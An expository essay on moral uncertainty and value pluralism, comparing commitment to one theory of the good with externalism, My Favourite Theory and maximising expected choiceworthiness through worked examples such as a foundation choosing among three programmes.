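# Moral uncertainty and value pluralism as alternatives to committing to one theory of the good

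## What it means to commit to one theory of the good, and what the alternatives are

A theory of the good, or axiology, is an account of which outcomes are better than which. Classical utilitarianism contains a simple one, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it holds, no matter who enjoys it. Other theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, or count knowledge and friendship as good in themselves. A theory of the good is only part of a moral theory, because it ranks outcomes but leaves open what anyone must do about them. Consequentialists add that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontologists base morality on principles of action, and many think that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. Virtue ethicists begin with what sort of person one should be.

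People disagree about which theory of the good is right, and a careful person may be unsure. One option is to choose a single theory and always act on it. Philosophers have developed three main alternatives. A person can divide her belief among several moral theories and take each into account when deciding what to do. She can hold that there are several basic values, none of which deserves her whole commitment. Or she can live by rules she shares with people who pursue different values, whatever she thinks of those values.

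### What commitment involves

To commit to one theory of the good is to believe that it is true, or at least likelier than any rival, and to adopt a policy of following it in every choice for which it implies an answer. A person can adopt this policy even if the belief is fairly weak. Someone who thinks utilitarianism has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, and each rival a smaller chance, might still always act as a utilitarian. Philosophers call this policy My Favourite Theory.

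*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If she commits to a theory on which everyone's welfare counts equally, she has an answer. She also has an answer for her next £20 and the £20 after that, and as the donations add up, her commitment starts to require sacrifice.

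Their second example is a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The tax would make people alive now worse off and, on balance, raise the welfare of future people. Ministers who commit to a theory that counts welfare equally whenever it occurs can derive their decision from it. But unlike Alice's choice, theirs would also bind citizens who reject the theory.

Designers can build a commitment to one theory of the good directly into a program. In single-objective optimisation, the program picks whatever scores highest on one numerical measure, so other goods count only if they raise that score. Any doubts the designers had about the measure don't affect the program's choices unless they built those doubts in too.

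A person can commit to one theory of the good without calculating all the time. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that a consequentialist who constantly tries to maximise good consequences may fail because she is trying to, in which case her own theory implies that she should deliberate in some other way. She may keep promises and look after her friends without calculating the consequences, and so behave much like a person with several basic values. The difference shows when someone asks her to justify these habits, because all her justifications ultimately appeal to good consequences.

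### Doubt, plurality and disagreement

Each of the three alternatives responds to a different situation, and writers on ethics easily slide from one to another.

*Moral uncertainty* is doubt about basic moral principles, as opposed to empirical facts. A single person can have it, as Alice does. A morally uncertain person may well believe that exactly one theory is true but be unable to tell which. The broader term "normative uncertainty" also covers doubt about the correct theory of rational choice or of knowledge.

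*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. Its opposite, value monism, is the view that all values reduce to one basic value. Pluralism doesn't involve doubt, so someone can hold it with complete confidence. It also differs from relativism, since a pluralist can think that many value systems are mistaken.

Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism reserves the name "foundational pluralism" for the more radical view that these goods do not all reduce to one basic value. G. E. Moore, writing in 1903, recognised many kinds of good thing but held that all of them are good through one simple property, goodness, which they have in varying amounts. He is therefore a foundational monist. W. D. Ross, in 1930, listed several basic duties that do not all reduce to one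 common principle, which makes him a foundational pluralist. Some theories are hard to classify. If well-being is the only value, but "well-being" is a collective name for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, the theory may be monist in name only.

*Disagreement with other people* is a practical problem about living together. Political philosophers ask what limits a government may place on people's freedom to act on their own values, and they sometimes also call this subject "value pluralism". A defence of toleration can rest on the claim that there are many real values, as Isaiah Berlin's did, but a monist can favour toleration too.

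The three situations can occur separately. A hedonist who wonders whether the satisfaction of desires, rather than pleasure, might be the only good is uncertain but not tempted by pluralism. Ross was a pluralist, but not because he was undecided between theories. Two neighbours who are each certain of a different monist theory face neither uncertainty nor pluralism, yet they still have to agree on who may do what in their street. Complete moral knowledge would end the hedonist's uncertainty. It would not remove pluralism, if pluralism is true, and it would help the neighbours only if both of them acquired it and cared to act on it.

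These situations can also overlap. Pluralism is itself a theory, so someone can be unsure whether it is true. Disagreement with others can be a reason for doubt, so it is useful to know how much people who study the subject disagree.

### How far philosophers disagree

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey put 100 philosophical questions to academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. One question asked them to choose among the three main families of moral theory, and respondents could endorse more than one. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give these shares for the 1,741 who answered it:

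| Answer | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Anything else, including combinations | – | 33.8% |

No family comes near a majority, even on the generous count. About 15 per cent of respondents endorsed a combination, and 31 people wrote in "pluralism". The figures don't show why people combined answers. Someone who leans toward both deontology and consequentialism may be unsure which is right, which is moral uncertainty, or may think that each is partly right, which is closer to pluralism.

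The question also concerns whole moral theories, of which a theory of the good is only one part. A separate question about well-being bears more directly on the good. Of the 967 people who answered it, 53 per cent favoured an "objective list" view, according to PhilPeople. On this view, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Another 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism. Since objective lists usually contain several items, most of these philosophers seem to lean toward the view that more than one thing makes a life go well.

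The survey has obvious weaknesses as a sample. Only 23 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed it, and both the questions and the respondents came mainly from the English-language analytic tradition. If 37 per cent of respondents support a view, it does not follow that the view has a 37 per cent chance of being true, and the organisers did not claim that philosophical opinion converges on the truth.

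The survey does support a more modest conclusion: high confidence in any one theory seems hard to justify, though this leaves open how to act without it. Whichever of these families a philosopher prefers, most of her trained colleagues do not endorse it, and to be certain she needs some explanation of their error. Waiting for consensus also looks unpromising. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. One of the larger shifts, about four points away from consequentialism and toward virtue ethics, did not bring philosophers closer to agreement.

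### From probable opinions to expected rightness

Catholic theologians debated how to act when moral opinions conflict. MacAskill and colleagues trace the early discussion to Bartolomé de Medina, a Spanish Dominican who published a commentary on Aquinas in 1577. Medina's doctrine, later known as probabilism, allowed a person to follow a moral opinion backed by solid reasons or a serious authority, even when the contrary opinion had better support. "Probable" here meant something like "worthy of approval" and had little to do with statistics.

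Many Jesuit confessors adopted probabilism in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement strongest in France, thought that it excused almost anything, since a learned authority could usually be found for the convenient view. Blaise Pascal defended the Jansenists and ridiculed the Jesuits in his *Provincial Letters* of 1657. The strictest opponents of probabilism wanted a person in doubt to take the safer course, the one that ran no risk of sin. Alphonsus Liguori was still trying to resolve the dispute in the 1755 edition of his *Theologia Moralis*.

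Modern philosophers returned to the subject late. In 2020 MacAskill and colleagues counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart brought decision theory to the subject and argued that a person in moral doubt should choose the act with the greatest expected moral rightness. The theologians had asked how well supported an opinion must be before one may act on it, and their strictest critics had asked what one risks by being wrong. Lockhart's proposal combines both considerations in one calculation.

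### Credence, choiceworthiness and expected value

That calculation starts from *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim or theory, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The numbers make arguments explicit, though nobody's credences in moral theories are precise to two decimal places.

A 1991 example from Frank Jackson shows why credence alone is not enough to decide how to act. Jill, a physician, must treat John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If she wants the drug most likely to be the best one, she must rule out A, because she knows that either B or C is better. Yet she plainly ought to prescribe A, and we would blame her for prescribing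 B even if it happened to cure him.

The standard explanation is that Jill should weigh how good or bad each result would be as well as how likely it is. The *expected value* of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value:

EV(option) = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a perfect cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has an expected value of 90 if we treat the partial cure as certain. On these numbers, Jill would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B was the cure for it to be the better choice.

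Jill's doubt is about pharmacology. We can apply the same reasoning to moral doubt by replacing the probabilities of outcomes with credences in moral theories, and the values of outcomes with *choiceworthiness*, which is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory. The term is deliberately broad enough to cover deontological theories as well as consequentialist ones. For example, a theory that forbids lying can give a lie low choiceworthiness even when the lie would have good results.

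Philosophers dispute whether expected-utility reasoning can legitimately be extended to moral doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions calls it unclear how, if at all, this would work. There is at least some reason to think that choices under moral doubt can be better or worse. Suppose that every theory Alice takes seriously forbids one option and permits another. MacAskill and colleagues observe that something has gone wrong if she picks the forbidden one, even if the true theory, to which she gave no credence, favours it.

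### A foundation with three programmes

An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A foundation, endowed long ago by a mining company, can pay for only one of three programmes. Programme A is a cheap health campaign that would reach millions of people, few of them among the very poorest. Programme B would build clinics for several thousand destitute villagers, whom the company once drove off their land, and for the much larger population of the surrounding district. Programme C would rebuild the villagers' homes and water supplies.

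The trustees agree on the facts and divide their belief among three theories. On theory 1, only total welfare matters. Theory 2 gives priority to the worst off, so that a benefit counts for more the worse the life of the person who receives it. Theory 3 puts duties of justice first, including the duty to repair a wrong. The theories score the programmes for choiceworthiness as follows:

| | Credence | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
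|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1: total welfare | 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Theory 2: priority to the worst off | 0.35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Theory 3: duties of justice | 0.25 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Theories 2 and 3 rank the programmes in the same order, C above B above A, and theory 1 reverses that order. No theory puts B first. In that respect B resembles Jill's drug A, which she knows is not the best option.

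What the trustees can learn from the table depends on whether the rankings are ordinal or cardinal. An *ordinal* ranking gives only the order of the options, so if theory 1's ranking is ordinal, the scores 3, 2 and 1 would do just as well. A *cardinal* ranking also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between options. On theory 1, the step from A down to B (2 points) is a quarter of the step from B down to C (8 points). That proportion stays the same if every score is multiplied by the same positive number and the same constant is added to each. Doubling the scores and adding 5, for instance, gives 25, 21 and 5, with gaps of 4 and 16. Philosophers call this an interval scale, or a ratio scale if it also has a natural zero. Some theories do not give even a complete order, because they treat certain options as incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally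 good.

The scores here are cardinal, and we assume for now that they share a scale, so that one point on theory 1 represents as much at stake as one point on theory 3. Jill's case didn't need this assumption, because all her numbers measured how John would fare. But the trustees' numbers measure welfare, priority and justice, and multiplying every score in theory 1's row by ten would not change that theory's evaluation of the programmes.

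## Acting on one moral theory

The trustees could avoid comparing points of welfare with points of justice by acting on a single theory. Two groups of philosophers defend this policy but disagree about which theory to follow. Externalists hold that people ought to follow the true moral theory, whatever they believe, while defenders of My Favourite Theory favour the one people think most likely to be true.

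### Externalism

A planter in 1800 might have been 90 per cent confident in a moral theory that permits slavery. Few people today would say that his confidence affected whether he ought to free the people he had enslaved. Externalists, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, take the same view of moral belief in general. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and on her information about the facts, but not on how confident she is in different moral theories.

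Externalism supports commitment to one theory. If utilitarianism is true, the committed utilitarian does what she ought to do, while someone who hedges, by picking an option because it does tolerably well on several theories, goes wrong whenever that option isn't the utilitarian act. But nobody can use externalism as a method, because it doesn't tell anyone which theory is true.

These externalists accept that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, so they need to explain why ignorance of pharmacology changes what a doctor ought to do while ignorance of morality does not. MacAskill and colleagues make this challenge with a variant of Jackson's case. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a vial each would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that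 welfare adds up across individuals, but thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

| | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so an externalist has to say that Susan ought not to do it, even though each alternative risks a much more serious wrong. One response is that "ought" has more than one sense. Susan ought, in an objective sense, to give the whole vial to one patient, though she can't tell which, but she ought to split it in a sense that takes account of her doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accept several legitimate senses and others insist on one. MacAskill and colleagues think there must be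 two, because Susan can conclude that she ought to split the drug without losing confidence in the two views on which it is wrong.

They then suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has spent years thinking about the moral status of animals. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But on either view the best act is to give the drug to the right patient immediately and keep the $5, so an externalist can't explain why she should buy the letter.

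An externalist can still reply that this other "ought" is not worth obeying. Weatherson and Harman have given three main reasons for thinking so.

### Caring about rightness as such

Weatherson argues that hedging requires a bad motive. He draws on Michael Smith's 1994 idea that a good person cares about what makes acts right, such as a friend's recovery or a promise she has made, and not about rightness as such. On this view, someone who visits a friend in hospital purely because visiting is right has made a fetish of morality. Jill can choose the safe drug out of concern for John, but it is harder to find a similar motive for Susan. If chimpanzee welfare has no value, her only motive for splitting the drug seems to be a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be.

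MacAskill and colleagues answer that Susan can care about Charlotte's suffering for its own sake and also care about acting rightly. She seems to need both concerns, since people who discover that something they do is wrong ought to change what they care about, and someone with no interest in rightness would have no reason to. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, remarks that moral inquiry itself is hard to make sense of unless people are uncertain about morality. A student who asks whether eating meat is wrong wants to know the answer before she knows what would make it wrong. If that motive is respectable when she studies the question, it can hardly be a fetish when she decides what to eat.

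Weatherson also makes a concession that leaves room for a good deal of moral hedging. He allows that a person may decently avoid an act because it might be cowardly or amount to free riding. Cowardice and free riding are "thick" moral notions, which both describe and judge an act. Someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty can then hedge between the two without thinking about rightness as such.

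In another of Weatherson's cases, this one about self-interest, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it possible but unlikely that appreciating beauty would be good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake in going home, which suggests that doubt about what is good for us gives us no reason to hedge. But by stopping, Bob would presumably give up a more enjoyable half hour. MacAskill and colleagues change the case so that he chooses between two equally long and tiring routes, one of which passes great architecture. Taking that route then seems sensible.

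### Whether moral ignorance excuses

Harman starts from the claim that a Nazi who is certain his acts are right is still to blame for them, so a false moral belief is no excuse. This is because, she says, someone who believes a wrong act is required cares too little about the features that make it wrong. If even certainty doesn't excuse a wrong act, it seems odd that a credence of one half should change what Susan ought to do.

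MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. They defend Susan on the grounds that she has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and still can't settle the question, which isn't true of the Nazi. Blame and caution are also compatible. According to Sepielli, Alexander Guerrero denies that blameless moral ignorance always excuses, and therefore holds that a person is blameworthy for killing something that *might* have moral status.

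Sepielli concedes more to Harman. He accepts that a person's actual confidence is the wrong guide, and replaces it with what he calls epistemic probability, which does not depend on how confident anyone is. On his account, a fanatic's certainty counts for nothing if the fanatic's view is unreasonable.

I think externalists have their best reply here. Many philosophers think we can know basic moral truths by reflection alone, so anyone could in principle know them. If so, it is unclear why the true theory should not have a probability of 1 for everyone, and hedging would then have no purpose. Sepielli treats this as the main worry about his proposal. He answers that some moral knowledge is probably harder to acquire than the rest, but he doesn't work out how.

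### The regress

If Alice must hedge because she is unsure which moral theory is true, she needs a rule for hedging, and she may be unsure which rule is right. She then needs a rule for choosing between rules, and so on without end. Externalists avoid this regress because they deny that uncertainty about moral theories requires her to hedge.

Sepielli separates two problems here. The first is that rules at different levels may give conflicting verdicts. He replies that the person herself never faces this conflict. If she is certain of a rule, she acts on it and has no use for the level above. If she is unsure of it, it can't guide her, and she has to turn to a higher rule. The second problem is that she may find nothing to be certain of at any level and have to act on a leap of faith. Sepielli grants that this could happen, but even then the higher rules may give her some guidance by agreeing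 that she should do either of two acts and avoid the rest.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is unsure at every level at once. A person might be unsure at any given level, but it does not follow that she could be unsure at all of them together. Most people would struggle even to say what doubt at the fourth level means.

Sepielli's most effective reply is that externalists have the same problem. Jill may wonder whether to maximise expected value or avoid the worst outcome, and if she is unsure, she too needs a further rule. The regress can arise for anyone who thinks factual uncertainty should affect our choices, so it gives no special reason to ignore moral uncertainty.

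The regress may also resolve itself. Philip Trammell has proved that, under certain conditions, the values that ever-higher rules assign to an act converge on one number. For example, suppose Alice is unsure between two rules, which assign an act the values 4 and 8. One level up, she is unsure whether to take the midpoint, 6, or, more cautiously, the value a quarter of the way up from the lower one, 5. If she has the same doubt at the next level, the candidates are 5.5 and 5.25, and after that 5.375 and 5.3125. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and both values approach 5⅓.

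The example depends on strong assumptions. All the rules must give acts numerical values on a common scale, each new value must lie between the values from the level below, and the gap between values must keep shrinking towards zero. If Alice were unsure at every level whether to adopt the highest value or the lowest, the candidates would stay at 4 and 8 for ever. People who think that moral theories share no scale can't use the result.

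### When moral and factual beliefs depend on each other

In 2020, Abelard Podgorski raised a different problem for externalists. A person's factual beliefs sometimes depend on her moral beliefs, and if she then ignores her moral beliefs, she can choose an act that is worse whichever moral theory is true.

A donor has £1,000 to give and two possible causes. She gives a credence of 0.5 to a moral theory on which only cause 1 has value, and 0.5 to a rival theory on which only cause 2 does. A friend, whose moral judgement she trusts to be right nine times in ten, has written down the cause they think is better and sealed the note in an envelope. The donor must either send all the money to the cause named in the note, without opening the envelope, or divide the money between the two causes. Sending the full sum is worth 10 if it reaches the valuable cause and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing it is worth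 6 on either theory, because the first few hundred pounds do the most good.

An externalist applies the true theory to the donor's factual beliefs. The donor thinks the note is equally likely to name cause 1 or cause 2, so whichever theory is true, the envelope has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Dividing the money gives 6, so she ought to divide it.

But suppose cause 1 is the valuable one. Then her friend has probably realized this, and the envelope is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The same holds if cause 2 is the valuable one. So whichever theory is true, the envelope is worth 9, while dividing the money is worth 6.

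People who hedge can make the same mistake if they use one set of factual probabilities for every theory. They can correct it by calculating the probabilities separately for each theory, supposing that theory is true. Podgorski argued that only those who let moral uncertainty matter can do this. An externalist might try something similar by using the probabilities that hold given the true theory. But then, if cause 1 is the valuable one, the donor ought to accept odds of almost nine to one on a bet that the note names cause 1, when as far as she can tell the chances are even.

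### My Favourite Theory

My Favourite Theory (MFT) at least gives the donor and Alice a rule they can follow. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. He held that the judgements of different ethical theories can't be compared. Without a common measure of what is at stake, a person can't weigh a large loss on one theory against a small gain on another, so she can consider only how likely each theory is. Brian Hedden has used the same difficulty to question hedging altogether.

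Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman gave the policy its fullest defence in 2014. Part of its appeal is that it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens such comparisons to exchange rates between currencies, since a person can believe that each of two theories may be true without being committed to any rate between them. He also observes that the policy matches what many people do, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

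The other attraction is consistency. Consider a close rival, My Favourite Option, on which a person picks whichever act is most likely to be right. Suppose she divides her credence equally among three theories that rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

- X above Y above Z
- Y above Z above X
- Z above X above Y

Two of the three theories rank Z above X, two rank Y above Z, and two rank X above Y. If she starts with X, she will pay a small fee to exchange it for Z, another to exchange Z for Y, and a third to get X back. Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump, and some use similar reasoning to argue that a rational agent must have a single utility function. Someone who follows one theory with a consistent ranking can't be exploited this way.

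The simplest version of My Favourite Theory needs some changes. A person might be split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one. If she could follow either at will, she might sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish herself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore forbid her, in a tie, to follow the theory she has violated more recently. They add that when her favourite theory permits several options, she should consult the next most credible theory, and so on.

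These repairs do not address the objection that MFT is reckless. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 51 per cent credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Under MFT, she should choose A, even though this means accepting an almost even chance of doing something gravely wrong to avoid doing something slightly wrong.

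The trustees are in a similar position. Their favourite theory is theory 1, with a credence of 0.40, so under MFT they would choose programme A. If the theories share a scale, choosing A over B gains 2 points on theory 1 and loses 7 on theory 2 and 5 on theory 3. Gracely would reject that assumption, and the charge of recklessness can't be stated without it. But the trustees also have a combined credence of 0.60 in two theories that rank A last, and those rankings don't depend on a shared scale. Under My Favourite Option, they would choose C.

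### How to count theories

MFT also depends on where one theory ends and another begins. Suppose the trustees notice that theory 1 has two versions, which differ only over whether the welfare of insects counts. Both rank the three programmes exactly as before, and the trustees find them equally likely. Each version now has a credence of 0.20, so theory 2 becomes the favourite and the money goes to programme C. Further distinctions change the favourite again:

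| Theories the trustees divide in two | Highest credence | Programme chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Theory 1, at 0.40 | A |
| Theory 1 | Theory 2, at 0.35 | C |
| Theories 1 and 2 | Theory 3, at 0.25 | C |
| All three | Both versions of theory 1, at 0.20 each | A |

The trustees' opinion of each programme stays the same. They have only drawn finer distinctions on matters that make no difference to the choice.

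Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of one theory if and only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. The foundation might one day receive an application about pesticides, so the two versions of theory 1 count as separate theories, and A no longer comes first.

MacAskill and colleagues object that, under the principle, almost everyone has only a tiny credence in her favourite theory. In their example, Tracy is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but she doesn't know exactly how much more. She gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 versions of this view and 2 per cent to utilitarianism. MFT therefore requires her to act on utilitarianism, even in a choice where all 98 versions agree that the utilitarian option is wrong.

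Gustafsson replies that if the objection assumes Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. If it instead assumes that the 98 versions belong together, then there is a natural way of counting theories, and MFT can adopt it. He adds that a theory that contains an arbitrary number may deserve less credence for that reason, much as a monist might say of a theory with many basic values. The reply is clever, but in the second case Gustafsson only promises a better way of counting theories, and until somebody states one, the trustees don't know which programme to fund.

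### Gustafsson's retraction

A problem about sequences of choices eventually persuaded Gustafsson to reject MFT. A person gives theories P and Q a credence of 0.5 each. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not for which, and that reading it will raise her credence in the favoured theory to, say, 0.6. She will then choose between a bold option and a safe one, whose values depend on what the paper turns out to support:

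| | Her new credences | Bold option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper supports P | P 0.6, Q 0.4 | 5 on P, 1 on Q | 4 on P, 4 on Q |
| Paper supports Q | P 0.4, Q 0.6 | 1 on P, 5 on Q | 4 on P, 4 on Q |

If the paper supports P, then P becomes her favourite theory. On P the bold option is worth 5 and the safe one 4, so MFT requires the bold option. If the paper supports Q, MFT requires the bold option by the same reasoning. She therefore knows before she reads the paper that MFT will require the bold option, whichever theory the paper supports.

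To work out how good that plan is if P is true, she first needs the probability that the paper would support P in that case. The probability that P is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing this by her present credence in P, 0.5, gives 0.6. So if P is true, the bold plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The case is symmetrical, so the values are the same if Q is true. In general, if the paper raises her credence by ε, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 0.25.

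So MFT leads her to follow one plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory she takes seriously. Gustafsson thinks no adequate approach to moral uncertainty can do that. His argument compares 3.4 with 4 only within each theory, so a defender of MFT can't object that it compares stakes across theories.

She might instead choose the safe plan at the outset and stick to it. But she would then have to disregard the new moral argument when she encountered it, and it is hard to see why a plan she made on one particular day should bind her afterwards. Another objection is that the stakes in the example conveniently change with the content of the paper. Gustafsson accepts that this may look unrealistic and constructs a longer case without that feature.

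My Favourite Option and several methods that rescale theories or score their rankings fail on the same sequence of choices. Gustafsson concludes that anyone who refuses to compare stakes across theories will face the problem, unless she lets options she can no longer choose affect what she does now. If stakes can't be compared across theories, following MFT can therefore leave a person worse off in expectation on every theory she believes might be true. If they can, MFT is again open to the charge of recklessness, and the trustees have to explain why 2 points on theory 1 should outweigh 7 on theory 2 and 5 on theory 3.

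## Weighing theories by credence and stakes

The trustees don't have to choose a theory before they choose a programme. They could work out how strong the reasons for each programme are on every theory they take seriously, and give each theory weight in proportion to their credence in it. Philosophers call this policy maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The calculation has the same form as Jill's:

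EC(option) = C(T₁) × CW₁(option) + C(T₂) × CW₂(option) + …

Here C(T₁) is the person's credence in theory 1, and CW₁(option) is how choiceworthy the option is on that theory. For the foundation, the sums are:

- Programme A: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.5
- Programme B: 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 7 = 7.4
- Programme C: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.0

So the trustees should fund B, although no theory ranks it first. They don't need exact credences for this result. If the ratio between their credences in theories 2 and 3 stays the same, B comes first whenever their credence in theory 1 is between about 27 and 76 per cent.

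MEC also avoids two of the problems with My Favourite Theory (MFT). Dividing theory 1 into two versions makes no difference, because two credences of 0.20 contribute as much to the sum as one of 0.40. In the sequence of choices that led Gustafsson to give up MFT, the bold option has an expected choiceworthiness of 3.4 after the person reads the paper, and the safe option has 4, so she chooses the safe option whichever theory the paper supports.

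These sums assume a shared scale. If the stakes on theory 1 were ten times as large, A would beat B by 40.5 to 36.2.

A trustee who adopts MEC no longer commits herself to one theory of the good, but she must still give every option a single score and choose the one that scores highest. A value can affect that score only through a theory to which she gives some credence.

### From Lockhart to MacAskill

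Ted Lockhart published what seems to be the first modern article on moral uncertainty in 1977, long before his book on expected moral rightness. In 2006 Jacob Ross asked the related question of which theory a person should accept as a guide to action. He argued that she has some reason to prefer more probable theories and some reason to prefer theories on which her options differ more in value, because more is at stake if one of those is true.

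In *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin (2016) turn this suggestion into a rule to criticise it, though they note that Ross himself allowed for accepting a theory only in part. Under the rule, a person measures the gap between the best option and the average option on each theory, multiplies it by her credence in that theory, and follows the theory with the highest result. The trustees would get 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for theory 1, about 1.5 for theory 2 and 0.9 for theory 3, so they would follow theory 1 and fund programme A.

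Barry and Tomlin object to any approach that starts by selecting a theory, because no way of selecting one would lead the trustees to choose B. MacAskill and colleagues make the same objection with the case of Susan, who is certain that splitting the drug is slightly wrong. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), splitting it scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, while giving the whole vial to either patient scores 50.

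Andrew Sepielli defended a version of the expected-value approach in 2009, as did William MacAskill in his 2014 doctoral thesis. But in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord observed that philosophers often treated MEC as the default view without much positive argument for it. They gave such an argument in their 2020 book with Krister Bykvist.

### The parallel with empirical risk

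The argument is that moral and empirical uncertainty call for the same treatment. Imagine a prawn farmer who can kill her stock slowly or, at slightly higher cost, instantly. She thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that prawns can suffer. Nobody would advise her to ignore that chance just because it is below 50 per cent. Now suppose she is sure that prawns suffer, but gives only 49 per cent credence to the view that their suffering matters morally. The possible wrong is as serious and as likely as before, so it is hard to see why she could ignore it now.

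People often can't tell which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt could call for different decisions, she might have reason to spend a great deal finding out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

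People can reasonably assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths are necessary truths, just as they can to mathematical claims. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. The example also weakens the externalists' suggestion that the true moral theory has a probability of 1 for everyone, since anyone could in principle discover the digit by reflection too. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every necessary truth, and MacAskill and colleagues leave that problem unsolved, but it arises for mathematical bets whatever one thinks about moral uncertainty.

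The parallel supports using one rule for both kinds of doubt, but it doesn't by itself establish the formula. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, think the right rule for ordinary risk may give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if Buchak is right, MEC needs the same adjustment. Extra caution would strengthen the trustees' case for B, because B scores at least 7 on every theory, while A and C each score 0 on one.

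### Meat and money

Diet is a standard example of moral hedging. Jane can order foie gras or vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so MacAskill and colleagues think ordering the foie gras would clearly be a mistake.

Real choices are rarely so convenient. MacAskill (2019) points out in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that someone who sees no moral reason against eating meat usually has a reason of self-interest to eat it, so she has to consider how much is at stake on each side. Suppose her pleasure in the meat is worth 1, and that if animals matter, ordering it is worse than ordering the risotto by 20. If her credence that animals matter is p, MEC favours the risotto when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which is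 when p is above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

On these invented numbers, she can order the meat only if she is more than 95 per cent sure that animals don't matter. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone should be that confident about a disputed moral question. They cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs in this way, but since people are overconfident about almost everything else, they are probably overconfident about ethics too.

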